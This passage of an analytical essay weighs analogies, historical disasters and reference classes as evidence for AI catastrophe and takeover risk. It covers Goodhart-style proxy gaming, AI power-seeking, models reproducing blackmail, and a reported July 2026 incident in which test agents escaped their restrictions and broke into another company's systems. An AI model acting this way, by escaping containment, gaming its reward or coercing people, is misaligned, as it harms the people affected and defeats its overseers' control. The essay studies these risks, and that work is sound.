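The critics objected similarly to comparisons with human evolution, which Miller uses in his entry on non-reproductive sex. Natural selection gave people desires that used to result in children, and contraception now lets them satisfy those desires without having any. Miller thinks an AI system's reward could diverge from its makers' wishes in the same way. The critics replied that nobody trained a person in the Stone Age and then moved them to a modern city. People learn throughout their lives, so our ancestors and modern people are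 more like two systems trained separately than one system in a new environment.

One could answer that our genes still come from ancestors who lived in very different conditions, and that the genes correspond to the trained system. The two sides therefore disagree about what belongs in each column, which Hesse's table would have made obvious at the start.

Several people defended analogies as a way to make one specific point. Physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields to shaken strings, and the comparison is still useful even though a string can tie up a parcel and a field can't. On this view, it is a mistake to ask whether AI is more like an alien or a dog overall, because a comparison can be sound for one purpose and misleading for another. Bartha's test implies the same.

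Others suggested ranking analogies below explicit models and reference classes but still giving them some weight. People could respond to an analogy with a rival one, then discuss which similarities matter. The line between an analogy and a reference class isn't sharp, because a reference class is only as good as people's agreement about what belongs in it. The critics had asked for systematic searches instead of handpicked examples. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, had already collected reference classes for a catastrophe from superhuman AI, and knew of no earlier attempt to do so.

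Analogies also seem hard to replace altogether. A person who expects future AI to be friendly because today's chatbots are friendly is also drawing an analogy, with chatbots as the source and future AI as the target. Chatbots may be a better source than chimpanzees, but their familiarity can make people overconfident about much more capable systems.

The critics' complaint applies to many of Miller's endings, although the defenders are right that analogies are legitimate and probably unavoidable. The tumour is a clear example of the problem. Cancer cells take over the body's resources because the cells that multiply fastest leave the most descendants. Training usually adjusts a single system towards a higher score, with no rival copies multiplying. An AI system might still seek power because power helps with almost any goal, but that argument doesn't depend on the comparison with cancer.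 The phrase "digital neoplasm" vividly describes an outcome without giving a mechanism that would produce it.

### One pattern in three disasters

A writer can also study a few cases in depth. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) use three disasters to argue that the organisations building AI are prone to drift towards failure. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of the normalization of deviance in her study of the Challenger disaster. People break a safety standard, nothing bad happens, and after enough repetitions the breach becomes the new standard, even if nobody is reckless or dishonest.

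Before Challenger, engineers had repeatedly found erosion in the seals of the shuttle's booster rockets. Because each flight returned safely, the erosion came to seem acceptable. On the night before the launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that the seals could fail in the cold. Managers overruled them. By then the burden of proof had shifted from the people who wanted to fly to those who wanted to wait, who had to show that the launch was unsafe. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

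The other two cases are the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019. Barkett and colleagues use the three cases to illustrate four mechanisms and look for each mechanism in AI companies.

| Mechanism | Past case | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to deliver makes caution look like an obstacle | NASA's launch schedule had already slipped several times | Companies race each other, and the United States races China |
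| Past success passes for proof of safety | Shuttles had returned safely with eroded seals | Earlier models passed their tests and caused no catastrophe |
| Warnings don't reach the people who could act | Three Mile Island's operators handled small faults informally, without reporting them | Safety teams work apart from the people who decide on releases |
| Outside oversight loses its independence | Boeing employees did much of the safety certification for the American aviation regulator | Companies write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies |

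This comparison needs fewer assumptions than one between a conqueror and a superintelligence, because both cases involve organisations of people. A deadline can affect a manager at an AI company much as it affected one at NASA. The longer accounts also make Bartha's steps easier to apply, since a reader can see what each failure depended on and look for the same conditions in an AI company.

Barkett and colleagues chose these disasters because investigators had documented them unusually well. They acknowledge that the cases show "how the dynamics operate, not how often they end in failure". Yet they argue that AI organisations are predisposed to drift towards failure, which sounds like a claim about frequency. They cite a review of 33 studies that found similar dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. The review is better evidence than their own three cases that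 the pattern recurs, but it doesn't show how many organisations noticed the drift and corrected it.

It's also unclear whether the three disasters follow one pattern. Barkett and colleagues say the disasters share a structure, but also that the mechanisms "appeared singly" in the past and now occur together in AI companies. If each disaster mainly illustrates a different mechanism, there are only one or two cases of each mechanism. The Boeing history fits a shared structure better, because competition with Airbus and weak oversight both contributed to the disaster.

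They discuss several limits of their analogy. AI researchers are more aware of these dangers than people at NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage, although awareness may not help if the incentives stay the same. Companies and governments also work under different pressures, but the argument mostly treats them alike.

Another difference is that an engineer can inspect a seal and measure how far it has eroded, but it's often unclear whether an AI system's odd behaviour is a warning sign at all. Barkett and colleagues say that this "heightens the concern", since people can't correct what they can't see. But it also weakens the comparison more than they allow, because normalization requires people to notice a problem and get used to it. A danger that nobody notices could be worse than the one at NASA, but it would come about in a different way.

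Barkett and colleagues point to a warning sign from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restrictions and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident shows that containment can fail. To show normalization, they would also need evidence that OpenAI had seen smaller escapes earlier and come to accept them, and they don't provide any.

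They admit having no decisive evidence about AI companies. Safety researchers have resigned and companies have rewritten their safety policies, which could mean that standards are slipping or that the companies are learning. They suggest comparing successive versions of the policies to find out which. Changes that follow new information about safety and make the limits clearer or stricter would suggest learning, while changes that follow competitors' moves and make the wording more permissive would suggest slipping standards. Anyone could start on this with published documents, though a revision that comes soon after both a safety incident and a rival's release would be hard to classify.

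## How much many cases from different fields add

The disasters that Barkett and colleagues studied all involved American engineering organisations, so a sceptic could blame something peculiar to those organisations. That objection is harder to make against Miller's catalogue, because its cases come from cells, markets, armies and software. The best argument for such a long and varied list is that if the same failure occurs in all of them, its cause probably doesn't depend on what a system is made of, and the failure might occur in AI too.

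Miller's entries on professional cycling and cuckoos show how the argument works. As drug testing became stricter, it caught the careless dopers but missed those with expert doctors. Host birds throw out eggs that look wrong, so the surviving cuckoos are those whose eggs look right. The cyclists wanted to win and knew they were cheating, but cuckoos don't plan anything, so ambition and intent can't be necessary for cheats to survive inspection. The two cases still share an inspection that removes only the cheats it can detect.

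Keynes argues in *The Collected Writings of John Maynard Keynes* that a new instance is valuable only because it may differ from the earlier ones in some new way. An eleventh cyclist would add very little to the first ten. In *Pure Induction* (1920), he also sets two conditions for new instances to support a generalisation. First, people need some other reason to think the generalisation might be true. Second, if it is false, there must be real doubt about whether the next instance will fit it. A catalogue can easily fail the second condition, because a loosely worded failure mode fits almost anything.

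### Multiplying the cases

A *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of evidence by dividing its probability if a hypothesis is true by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Here the hypothesis is that a failure mode is general, meaning it tends to appear wherever certain conditions hold, in any field. Suppose a compiler who looks into a new field has an 80 percent chance of finding the failure if it is general and a 40 percent chance if it isn't. Finding it then has a likelihood ratio of 2, which doubles the odds that the failure is general.

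What ten such cases are worth together depends on how they are related.

| Ten cases | Assumptions | Combined ratio | A reader who starts at 10 percent ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Each has a ratio of 2, and whether or not the failure is general, one case doesn't affect the chance of another | 2¹⁰ = 1,024 | 99 percent |
| One shared cause | Each has a ratio of 2, but the first case guarantees the other nine | 2 | 18 percent |
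| Three groups | Cases within a group stand or fall together, and the groups are independent | 2³ = 8 | 47 percent |
| Easy matches | The cases are independent, but the compiler has a 99 percent chance of finding each match if the failure is general and 90 percent if it isn't | 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 | 22 percent |

A reader could apply any of these rows to the same ten stories. Nobody has measured the probabilities for Miller's cases, so the figures only show how much the result depends on the assumptions.

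In the last row, each case has a ratio of 0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1. If the cases are independent, a hundred of them have a combined ratio of nearly 14,000. But that total depends on a difference of nine percentage points, which nobody could estimate reliably for a historical analogy. If the chance of finding a match is 97 percent whether or not the hypothesis is true, a hundred cases provide no evidence.

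### Many fields, one compiler

What philosophers call the *variety-of-evidence thesis* holds that varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly than similar evidence does. *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments* (Hartmann and Bovens, 2001) tests the thesis with a probability model in which an instrument is either reliable or gives random answers. In this model, two matching results from one instrument sometimes confirm a hypothesis more than one result from each of two instruments. According to *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence* (Landes, 2020), this happens because agreement makes the instrument itself look more reliable.

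Others have argued that a bad source is more likely to be biased than random. François Claveau's *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis* (2013) models bad sources as biased, and under that assumption two fully independent sources always do better than one. Claveau still found exceptions for partly independent sources, though Landes attributes them to measuring independence inconsistently. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* objects that in the original model a run of agreeing reports is never grounds for suspicion.

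That objection matters for a catalogue. Claveau and Grenier's *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* distinguishes variety in what the evidence tests from variety in the sources that report it. Miller's entries vary widely in subject, but he chose all of them, with help from AI.

Suppose a reader thinks a compiler is equally likely to be honest or biased. An honest compiler has the same 80 and 40 percent chances of finding the failure as before, while a biased one finds it in every field. Claveau and Grenier's formula for two reports extends easily to more. The combined ratio rises from about 1.3 with one case to 1.4 with three, but falls to 1.1 with ten. Ten cases that all show the failure are therefore weaker evidence than one, because an honest compiler would probably have come across a field without it by then.

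If ten different people had each checked one field and reported the failure, and each was as likely to be honest as biased, the combined ratio would be about 12. If a single compiler reported eight fields with the failure and two without it, the ratio would be about 28, because only an honest compiler would report the two fields without it.

Claveau and Grenier also found exceptions when the sources are probably reliable, and concluded that the thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". It is still a reasonable rule for choosing the next case, as long as the compiler also reports the fields where she found nothing.

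### Black holes in the laboratory

Physicists face a similar problem with black holes. Stephen Hawking predicted that they give off heat, but the radiation from any known black hole is far too weak to detect. In 1981 William Unruh pointed out that a fluid flowing inward faster than sound traps sound much as a black hole traps light, and that the same form of equation describes both. Physicists can build these fluid systems, called "dumb holes", in a laboratory, and in 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported observing the sound equivalent of Hawking's radiation in one.

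Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2016), in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, worked out when a laboratory result is evidence about real black holes. In their model, the equations must match, and the laboratory model and the black hole model must both be supported by an assumption that physicists are unsure is true. Their example is that unknown physics at extremely high frequencies makes no significant difference to the radiation. In a catalogue, the corresponding assumption is that the failure doesn't depend on the material.

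Each new kind of dumb hole makes the shared assumption more credible, but each adds less than the last. If a physicist became certain of the assumption, her confidence that black holes radiate would rise only to the level she already thought the assumption would justify if true. With the illustrative values Dardashti and colleagues use, three or four experiments provide most of the possible gain.

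This limit explains how two people can read the same catalogue and reach very different conclusions. Suppose both start with a 10 percent chance that some failure mode is general. The first thinks AI has a 90 percent chance of sharing the failure if it is general and a 10 percent chance otherwise. The second doubts that machines behave like organisms and institutions, and puts those chances at 30 and 20 percent. Before reading any cases, the first gives AI an 18 percent chance of having the failure, and the second gives it 21 percent. If the catalogue made both certain that the failure was general, their estimates would rise to 90 and 30 percent. More cases couldn't resolve this disagreement, because it is about how similar AI is to the things in the catalogue.

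Dardashti and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, physicists learn less about black holes from an experiment if they were already confident in the laboratory model. Similarly, people learn less from another case of an army seizing a treasury than from the case of a cuckoo, because most already expect such things of soldiers.

*What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (2018) rejects the whole approach. Experiments can show that anything the black hole model describes will radiate. But physicists want to know whether the model describes real black holes, and the argument assumes from the start that it might. The paper compares this to observing thousands of conscious people to find out whether the population of China, as a single system, is conscious. A sceptic would say that an observer who studied individuals, however many, hadn't studied the population as a whole.

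The objection is correct that studying dumb holes can't show that they are relevant to black holes, and that studying historical disasters can't show that they are relevant to AI. But it goes too far if it means that nobody can learn from these cases. Someone with separate reasons to think that AI belongs with the other cases should become more worried as the cases accumulate, but those reasons have to come from studying AI.

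A catalogue also has a weakness that experiments don't, because its readers may already know the facts in it. Dardashti and colleagues discuss Bartha's view that an analogy can't raise the probability of a hypothesis, because people already knew the facts it draws on. Many of Miller's readers had probably taken Volkswagen into account before reading his essay. But few will have heard of the traders in Bangladesh who coloured turmeric with a lead compound to make it look better, so that entry could reasonably change their minds.

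### Sorting the catalogue by cause

A rough sort of Miller's 104 entries gives three groups.

| Main cause of the failure | Entries | Examples | Main difficulty in applying it to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ambition, fear or institutions | 78 | The Janissaries, doping, Pearl Harbor | An AI system may lack the human drives |
| Evolution, including the tastes it gave people | 16 | Cancer, cuckoos, engineered food | Evolution works through reproduction, and training usually doesn't |
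| Automated systems | 10 | Knight Capital, power grids, social media ranking | Several of the systems weren't pursuing any goal |

Someone else might classify half a dozen entries differently. Launch-on-warning, for example, involves both frightened leaders and automatic sensors. But the human group would still be by far the largest. Its cases also aren't independent. Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Mamluks and Janissaries both belonged to a long tradition of slave armies.

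The entries for most failure modes are much less varied than the catalogue as a whole. Only three failure modes (power asymmetry, proxy optimisation and the rewriting of values) have entries from all three groups. Five have only human entries: hired power, competitive races, suffering, collective gambles and entrenchment.

It hardly matters that the precedents for races, gambles and entrenchment involve people, because people would also be mostly responsible for those failures with AI. It matters a great deal for hired power, where the AI system takes the place of the guards. We can't tell from ten treacherous armies whether the failure would still occur without human ambition. For deception, we have the example of cuckoos, which deceive other birds without any human involvement.

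Miller replies that an AI system could seek power without ambition, as long as it was competent. On this view, optimisation and competition explain the behaviour in every group. Guards came to do whatever earned them money, tumours whatever left more descendants, and ranking software whatever got more clicks. Evolution is good evidence for part of this, since it has produced deception and takeover without anyone wanting them.

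"Optimisation" can become as loose a label as "an opponent got around a safeguard". When relays in a power grid trip one after another and black out a region, nothing in the grid is optimising for a blackout. The Janissaries served loyally for generations before they rebelled, presumably acting in their own interest then too. To be useful, the explanation must include the conditions under which optimisation leads to betrayal rather than good service.

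Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, give a different reason to take the human cases seriously. Language models learn from records of human behavior, including treaties, lawsuits and threats, so they can reproduce coercion without having human drives. Sornette and colleagues regard blackmail as an extreme form of ordinary bargaining, in which one side has far more leverage, and expect it mainly when the stakes are high and the model has few other options. If they are right, Miller's cases of armies and empires are more relevant to language models than his cases of parasites.

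However, human writing also contains a great deal of cooperation, and Sornette and colleagues say this is why models are usually helpful. Training data that describes the Praetorian Guard's betrayals also describes soldiers who kept their oaths. Their argument supports studying how people behave under pressure in general, which a list of betrayals covers only in part.

### Proxy gaming: four mechanisms under one name

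Proxy optimisation has the best-understood mechanism in the catalogue. Under *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided the law into four variants, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains two of them in more detail.

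| Variant | Why the proxy fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy matches the goal imperfectly, so the highest scores are partly luck or irrelevant strengths | Choosing basketball players by height alone |
| Extremal | The proxy works over the usual range but not beyond it | A taste for sugar, which once led people to scarce nutrients, in a shop full of engineered food |
| Causal | Something else produces both the proxy and the goal, so raising the proxy doesn't help | Writing longer answers because informative answers tend to be long |
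| Adversarial | Someone with other aims manipulates the proxy | Adding melamine to milk |

Many of Miller's twelve entries fit the extremal or the adversarial variant. Drugs, engineered food and non-reproductive sex are extremal cases. Melamine, turmeric and credit ratings are adversarial, because sellers exploited the buyers' tests. Deepwater Horizon, the oil rig that exploded in 2010, doesn't fit any variant well. By Miller's account, each company on the rig met its own targets and nobody was responsible for the safety of the whole.

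An extremal failure needs only enough optimisation to push a measure outside its usual range. Drug users, for example, don't intend to subvert an evolved reward system, so it makes little difference to the comparison that an AI system may lack human motives. An adversarial failure, by contrast, requires a system that can work out how to manipulate its own score.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), the source of the example about long answers, studied what happens when training optimizes too hard for the scores of a *reward model*, a program that rates another model's answers. According to the paper, its results probably don't include adversarial effects, because the models of the time were too weak, and the trends it measured might break down once models can manipulate. The milk suppliers are therefore a better precedent for strong AI systems than for weak ones.

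How much harm a bad proxy does also depends on the size of its errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure as the true goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, optimizing the measure produces only a very weak form of Goodhart's law. For example, if the goal and the error follow independent bell curves of the same width, an option that scores 6 points above average on the measure is, on average, 3 points above average on the goal. Picking it still helps, but half as much as the score suggests.

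This changes if huge errors are common enough compared with huge real improvements. Among the top scores, a higher score then goes with a worse result, so someone who searches harder for the best score does more damage.

Miller's twelve entries can't show which kind of error an AI system's score will have, because he chose cases where the harm was serious. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) reviews studies of Goodhart's law and reports that none directly examines which models would be informative about a version of the law that ends in extinction.

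For proxy gaming, understanding the mechanism is more useful than adding cases. A developer who knows why a taste for sugar misleads people in a supermarket can check whether an AI system's score has been tested only over a narrow range, and more examples wouldn't make that check easier.

### Value drift: one name for several processes

Miller's six entries on value drift probably don't share a mechanism. Harvard, the Franciscans and some charitable foundations changed gradually as they promoted people who suited their new surroundings. Mary I of England reversed her father's break with Rome because she disagreed with him. Prions are misfolded proteins that make healthy proteins misfold in the same way. Trofim Lysenko's false theory of plant breeding survived in the Soviet Union because the state punished biologists who contradicted it. That case is mainly about a false belief, and the state's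 values needn't have changed.

Only the three kinds of organisation clearly support the same hypothesis. If each has a ratio of 2, their combined ratio is between 2 (if they all share one cause) and 8 (if they are independent). The remaining entries support other hypotheses, so their ratios can't be multiplied in to reach the 64 that six independent cases would give.

The label also fits too many cases. Almost any institution that has lasted for centuries has moved away from its founders' intentions, for many different reasons. A compiler would find examples nearly as easily if they had no common mechanism, which is close to the case of 0.99 against 0.90.

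A narrower claim would be that when an organisation selects each generation of leaders by current standards, small changes add up to a result that nobody chose. AI developers do something similar when they repeatedly retrain a system and keep the versions that do best on the latest tests. The claim implies that organisations that keep judging newcomers by the founders' rules should drift less. A historian could start testing this with the Carthusians, a medieval order famous for keeping its strict way of life while the Franciscans acquired property.

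## From past harms to a probability of catastrophe

Someone could accept that the same failures keep recurring, expect them in AI systems too, and still think the results will resemble the milk scandal, which was terrible but ended. A claim about how likely catastrophe is also needs a reason to expect far greater harm than in the past cases, and a way to estimate the probability.

### Disasters that ended

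The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, one of Miller's cases, briefly wiped almost $1 trillion off the value of American shares, but the fall and rebound took less than half an hour. Regulators traced it to one very large order to sell stock-index futures, followed by a wave of selling by high-frequency trading programs. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats the crash as a precedent for a gradual loss of control over AI. Traders had spent years handing the market over to algorithms before it happened.

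How the crash ended matters more for the likelihood claim than how it began. An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange halted trading in the contract for five seconds, after which its price steadied and began to recover. Stock exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. Because people could stop the trading and undo some of the damage, the crash doesn't show how likely an AI failure would be to leave them unable to do either.

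Chin chooses one precedent for each of six AI risks, and most of them were small or were eventually reversed. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five Americans. The Stuxnet computer worm reportedly wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges. Refrigerants damaged the ozone layer until governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out. For a sudden AI takeover, Chin uses the 1973 coup in Chile, where the armed forces overthrew an elected president and ruled for 17 years. This is the closest of the six to a lasting loss of control, but military rule ended after the dictator lost a referendum. Chin defines a catastrophe as harm on the scale of several million deaths or severe disruption to the global order. Only the Cold War, with its wars in countries such as Vietnam and Afghanistan, clearly reached that scale.

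*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates severe disasters from three permanent outcomes: human extinction, the collapse of civilisation beyond repair, and people's permanent loss of influence over the future while remaining alive and even prosperous. Evidence that AI could cause a terrible disaster doesn't establish any of these. People live in many different places and conditions, so some would probably survive and adapt even to an unprecedented disaster.

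They describe outcomes that begin with a disaster as a chain of events in which an AI failure has serious effects, the effects spread widely, people fail to stop them, civilisation suffers a disaster, and people then fail to preserve or rebuild what they need. Each link requires its own evidence. The Flash Crash had serious effects that spread widely within the financial markets, but the chain ended there because the effects were stopped.

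The five links depend on each other, so multiplying their individual probabilities would misstate the chance that the whole chain holds. An AI system that could prevent people from stopping it could probably also hinder them from rebuilding, so the later links would be more likely to hold once the third had. If the links were independent, the chain would have a 3 percent chance of holding at 50 percent per link, and a 59 percent chance at 90 percent per link. Sienicki and Sienicki don't multiply probabilities this way, and they warn against fitting every route into one equation.

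The third permanent outcome might not involve a disaster. People could hand over one decision after another, each time for a good reason, and discover much later that they couldn't take them back. Miller's entries on entrenchment are better evidence about this route than his deadliest cases because they show how dependence builds up, though they don't show that it lasts forever.

### Why nobody finds an extinction in their own past

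People can only observe a history in which humanity survived, so the fact that it has never died out offers little reassurance. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this biases estimates of risk. People who estimate the danger from asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars from their past frequency will systematically underestimate the events that leave no observers.

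Suppose disaster strikes half of 100 inhabited planets, and life survives on only one in ten of those. That leaves 50 planets that escaped the disaster and five that survived it. If historians from these 55 planets pooled their records, they would find a past disaster on five, or 9 percent, although the true rate was 50 percent. If the disaster always killed everyone, they would find none, whatever the true rate.

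Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, denies that this selection effect makes the historical record misleading, as does an earlier forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*. One argument for this view uses two groups of 100 planets. A disaster kills everyone on 50 planets in the dangerous group and on 10 in the safe group. Every surviving historian in both groups finds a clean record, but 90 planets in the safe group still have historians, compared with 50 in the dangerous group. The right odds for a historian to bet that she lives in the safe group are therefore 9 to 5. She would get the same odds by ignoring selection and treating her clean record as an ordinary observation, since the chance of a clean record is 90 percent in the safe group and 50 percent in the dangerous group.

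The argument works only if we can count our own survival as evidence, and philosophers disagree about whether we can. The dispute matters less for AI than for asteroids. If Ćirković and colleagues are right, the absence of a past extinction is very weak evidence about the risk of one. If Thomas is right, it is good evidence about asteroids, because humans have been exposed to them for hundreds of thousands of years, but still weak evidence about machines that nobody has built. Smaller disasters leave many survivors to record them, so this problem barely affects estimates of how often they happen.

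### How often disasters kill a large share of humanity

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt combined lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters. He found 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1 percent of the world's population within a decade, or about one every fifty years. The frequency of events fell roughly in proportion to the share of people killed, so one that kills 10 percent should happen about once in 500 years, which gives a 5 percent chance of one in the next 25 years.

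If the same pattern continued up to 100 percent, humanity would die out about once every 5,000 years. Steinhardt doesn't extend the pattern that far, and it almost certainly doesn't hold there. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years, long enough for sixty such extinctions. Our own survival may be biased evidence because of observer selection, since nobody would be here to count if humanity had died out. The fossil record of other species avoids that problem, and it shows that a species dies out about once in a million years, a rate 200 times lower. The pattern must therefore break down somewhere between a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity and one that kills everyone, and the historical data don't show where.

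The rates for smaller disasters are uncertain too. Steinhardt found that recorded catastrophes, even famines, became more common in the 1500s and again in the 1900s. Better farming should have made famines rarer, so he suspects that many earlier events are missing from the lists. The world has also been unusually calm since about 1960, and it isn't clear how long that will last.

All 11 events were wars, famines or epidemics. Steinhardt concludes that being a new technology isn't enough to put the risk from AI far above the historical rate, because people have invented many technologies and none has directly caused a catastrophe of this size. He looks instead for features that AI shares with the causes of such catastrophes. Some causes, such as changes in climate, were large from the start. Others grew because they could multiply, as diseases do, or because people organised to seize land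 and power. AI systems can copy themselves, and developers could probably train them to coordinate in larger groups than people can manage.

On these grounds Steinhardt adds 10 percentage points for AI to the 5 percent chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity in the next 25 years. Two-thirds of his 15 percent total is therefore a personal judgement about AI, and the rest comes from counting past events.

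He also examined how one species wipes out another. Most predators don't exterminate their prey, because the prey evolve defences and the predators starve when prey become scarce. Humans were an exception. Between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, roughly 34 percent of mammal species disappeared, compared with about 4 percent at the normal rate. Changes in the climate contributed, but most animals outside Africa and Eurasia had never encountered human hunters, who had other food when one species ran out. This suggests asking how long AI systems would need people to run power stations and make computer chips, since wiping us out during that time would also destroy what kept them running.

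Many of the worst disasters had several causes. The Black Death struck Europeans already weakened by famine, and many of the deaths in China's Taiping Rebellion came from drought, hunger and disease. Miller's catalogue lists most disasters under a single failure mode, which makes it easy to overlook how much of the damage came from causes acting together.

### Freitas-Groff's reference classes

Freitas-Groff tried to turn past events directly into probabilities for AI. He estimated the chance that superhuman AI would cause human extinction and the share of humanity's resources it would control. He calls his results *priors*, starting estimates that people should adjust once they consider specific arguments about AI. His main figures for the first fifty years are below, with the range in brackets after each average.

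| Past events | Chance of extinction | Share of resources controlled |
|---|---|---|
| The arrival of a more capable species | 6.7% (0–67%) | 6% (near 0–50%) |
| Other threats that people say could end humanity, such as asteroids and biological weapons | 0.005% (0–0.06%) | – |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9% (0.6–6.3%) | 14% (1–18%) |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% (0–0.1%) | 31% (34–69%) |
| Products with serious defects | 2.3% (near 0–59%) | – |
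| Governments and companies | – | 20% (5–50%) |

At least one of these figures is wrong, because the average for the economic share of AI is below its range. Freitas-Groff gave the most weight to new species, then to other extinction threats, and much less to the rest. He describes the work as rough and invites readers to change the weights.

His overall estimate for extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The average is either 0.03 percent or 4 percent, a more than hundredfold difference that comes from applying two standard ways of averaging to the same figures. The higher number is an ordinary weighted average, which a few large values can dominate. The lower number is a geometric average, which gives very small values much more influence. For example, the ordinary average of 10 percent and 0.001 percent is about 5 percent, while their geometric average is about 0.1 percent.

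#### The high end

The highest estimates come from the extinctions of large mammals after humans arrived. About half of the species and about two-thirds of the genera (the wider groups to which species belong) died out. No other group of cases gives a probability close to or well above 50%, except for some counts of product defects, which are far less serious than a disaster.

But other intelligent animals have appeared without causing mass extinctions. If humans are counted as one of eight great ape species, and the other seven wiped out nothing, the average species in the group eliminated about 6 percent of large mammal species. If humans are counted as one of about 450 primate species, the average falls to 0.1 percent. People who agree on which animals died out can still get answers that differ by a factor of 450, depending on whether they compare a superintelligence to humans alone or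 to all primates. Freitas-Groff acknowledges that humans may be the best comparison because they are the most intelligent of the group.

Readers suggested a closer comparison, the fate of other human species when *Homo sapiens* appeared. Freitas-Groff replied that we perhaps caused the extinction of one of about 18 species, the Neanderthals, or roughly 6 percent. He left this figure out of the study because the evidence is so unclear. Climate change may have caused many of those extinctions, and some groups interbred with our ancestors instead of simply dying out.

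The estimate also depends on how fast an AI system would change the world, and Freitas-Groff considers two possibilities. If the system changed the world no faster than early humans did, it would cause essentially no extinctions in its first fifty years. If its pace depended on how much computation it could perform, it could do in that time what took humans thousands of years.

#### The low end

The lowest estimates come from threats such as asteroids and supernovae. Freitas-Groff thinks these estimates are probably too low for AI, because an AI system with a reason to kill people might pursue the survivors, unlike an asteroid.

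Estimates based on deaths linked to present-day AI systems are also low, but they provide almost no information. Freitas-Groff fitted several standard curves to the few recorded deaths to estimate the chance of an incident that kills eight billion people. A normal distribution, or bell curve, gives a chance of practically zero. A Pareto distribution, which allows for rare but enormous events, gives between about 2 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 a year. None of the curves passed a test of fit to the data, so the result depends on which curve he chose to extrapolate far beyond anything observed.

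Product defects raise a similar problem. More than half of American car models are recalled within fifty years, but the chance of dying from a defective batch of meat may be around one in five billion. Freitas-Groff includes both figures but considers neither very informative. Recalls are too common to be a useful comparison for extinction, and one person dying from bad meat is too different from it.

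#### Counting inventions by hand

The calculation for earlier inventions is simple enough to do on paper. Suppose people have made *n* inventions that looked capable of ending humanity, and none did. Freitas-Groff starts with a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, a standard choice for someone who knows almost nothing about a probability. It works as if one invention had already been tested and had come out half a disaster and half a success. The estimated risk from the next invention is

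(0.5 + number of extinctions) / (1 + *n*).

With no extinctions, the estimate becomes 0.5 / (*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of inventions examined. It starts at 50 percent when *n* is zero, then falls to 0.5 / 8, or about 6 percent, after seven inventions and to 0.5 / 81, or 0.6 percent, after eighty.

| Inventions counted | Freitas-Groff's prior | Another common prior, Beta(1, 1) | Risk per invention that would still leave a 1 percent chance of no extinction so far |
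|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6% | 11% | 48% |
| 10 | 5% | 8% | 37% |
| 80 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 6% |

These counts roughly match the ways Freitas-Groff searched a list of historic inventions. He got about eighty by counting every invention for which he could construct a story of near-extinction, and about ten by grouping similar inventions together. He got about seven by working out what share of today's emerging technologies have plausible claims of extinction risk and applying that share to the past. A reader who counts dynamite and the machine gun separately will therefore get a lower risk from AI than one who groups them together as weapons, even though the grouping provides no evidence about AI.

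The last column shows how little a short record rules out. If each of seven inventions had carried a 48 percent chance of ending humanity, humanity would still have had a 1 percent chance of surviving them all. Anyone alive to use the formula will also always count zero extinctions, so Ćirković and colleagues would object to treating those safe inventions as ordinary successes.

Freitas-Groff regards the result as more of an upper limit, because it leaves out everything else we know, including how long humans have survived. The result also depends on the assumption that a superintelligence belongs on the same list as earlier inventions, which is much of what people disagree about.

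#### What control of resources means

Freitas-Groff's estimates of the share of resources AI would control range from 5 to 60 percent, with averages of 16 and 26 percent. The highest figures come from forecasts of how much work machines could automate. The lowest come mostly from comparisons with animals, since most primates control almost no resources. He was surprised that these figures were so much higher than those for extinction.

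Freitas-Groff explained in reply to a reader that the 5 to 60 percent figures refer to how much of civilisation's future value would depend on what AI systems do, not to the chance that AI takes over. AI could be extremely important in this sense while people still decided what the systems do. In the same reply he guessed, in what he called "rough, nebulous terms", that AI would erode human autonomy over about 10 percent of our future. He also said that his final estimates for all these risks were higher than the priors in the study.

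This makes the study hard to use as evidence for a particular number, but the study does weaken two extreme positions. Someone who dismisses the risk as one in a billion has to explain why almost every way of counting gives a much higher figure. Someone who thinks extinction is nearly certain can draw that conclusion from these past events only by relying heavily on the mammoths.

### Choosing a reference class

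The trouble with counting great apes or inventions is an instance of the *reference class problem*. Any event belongs to many classes, and these often have different base rates. The philosopher Alan Hájek uses his own chance of living to eighty as an example. He is a man, a non-smoker and a philosophy professor with two vowels in his surname, and the share of people who reach eighty may differ in each of those groups.

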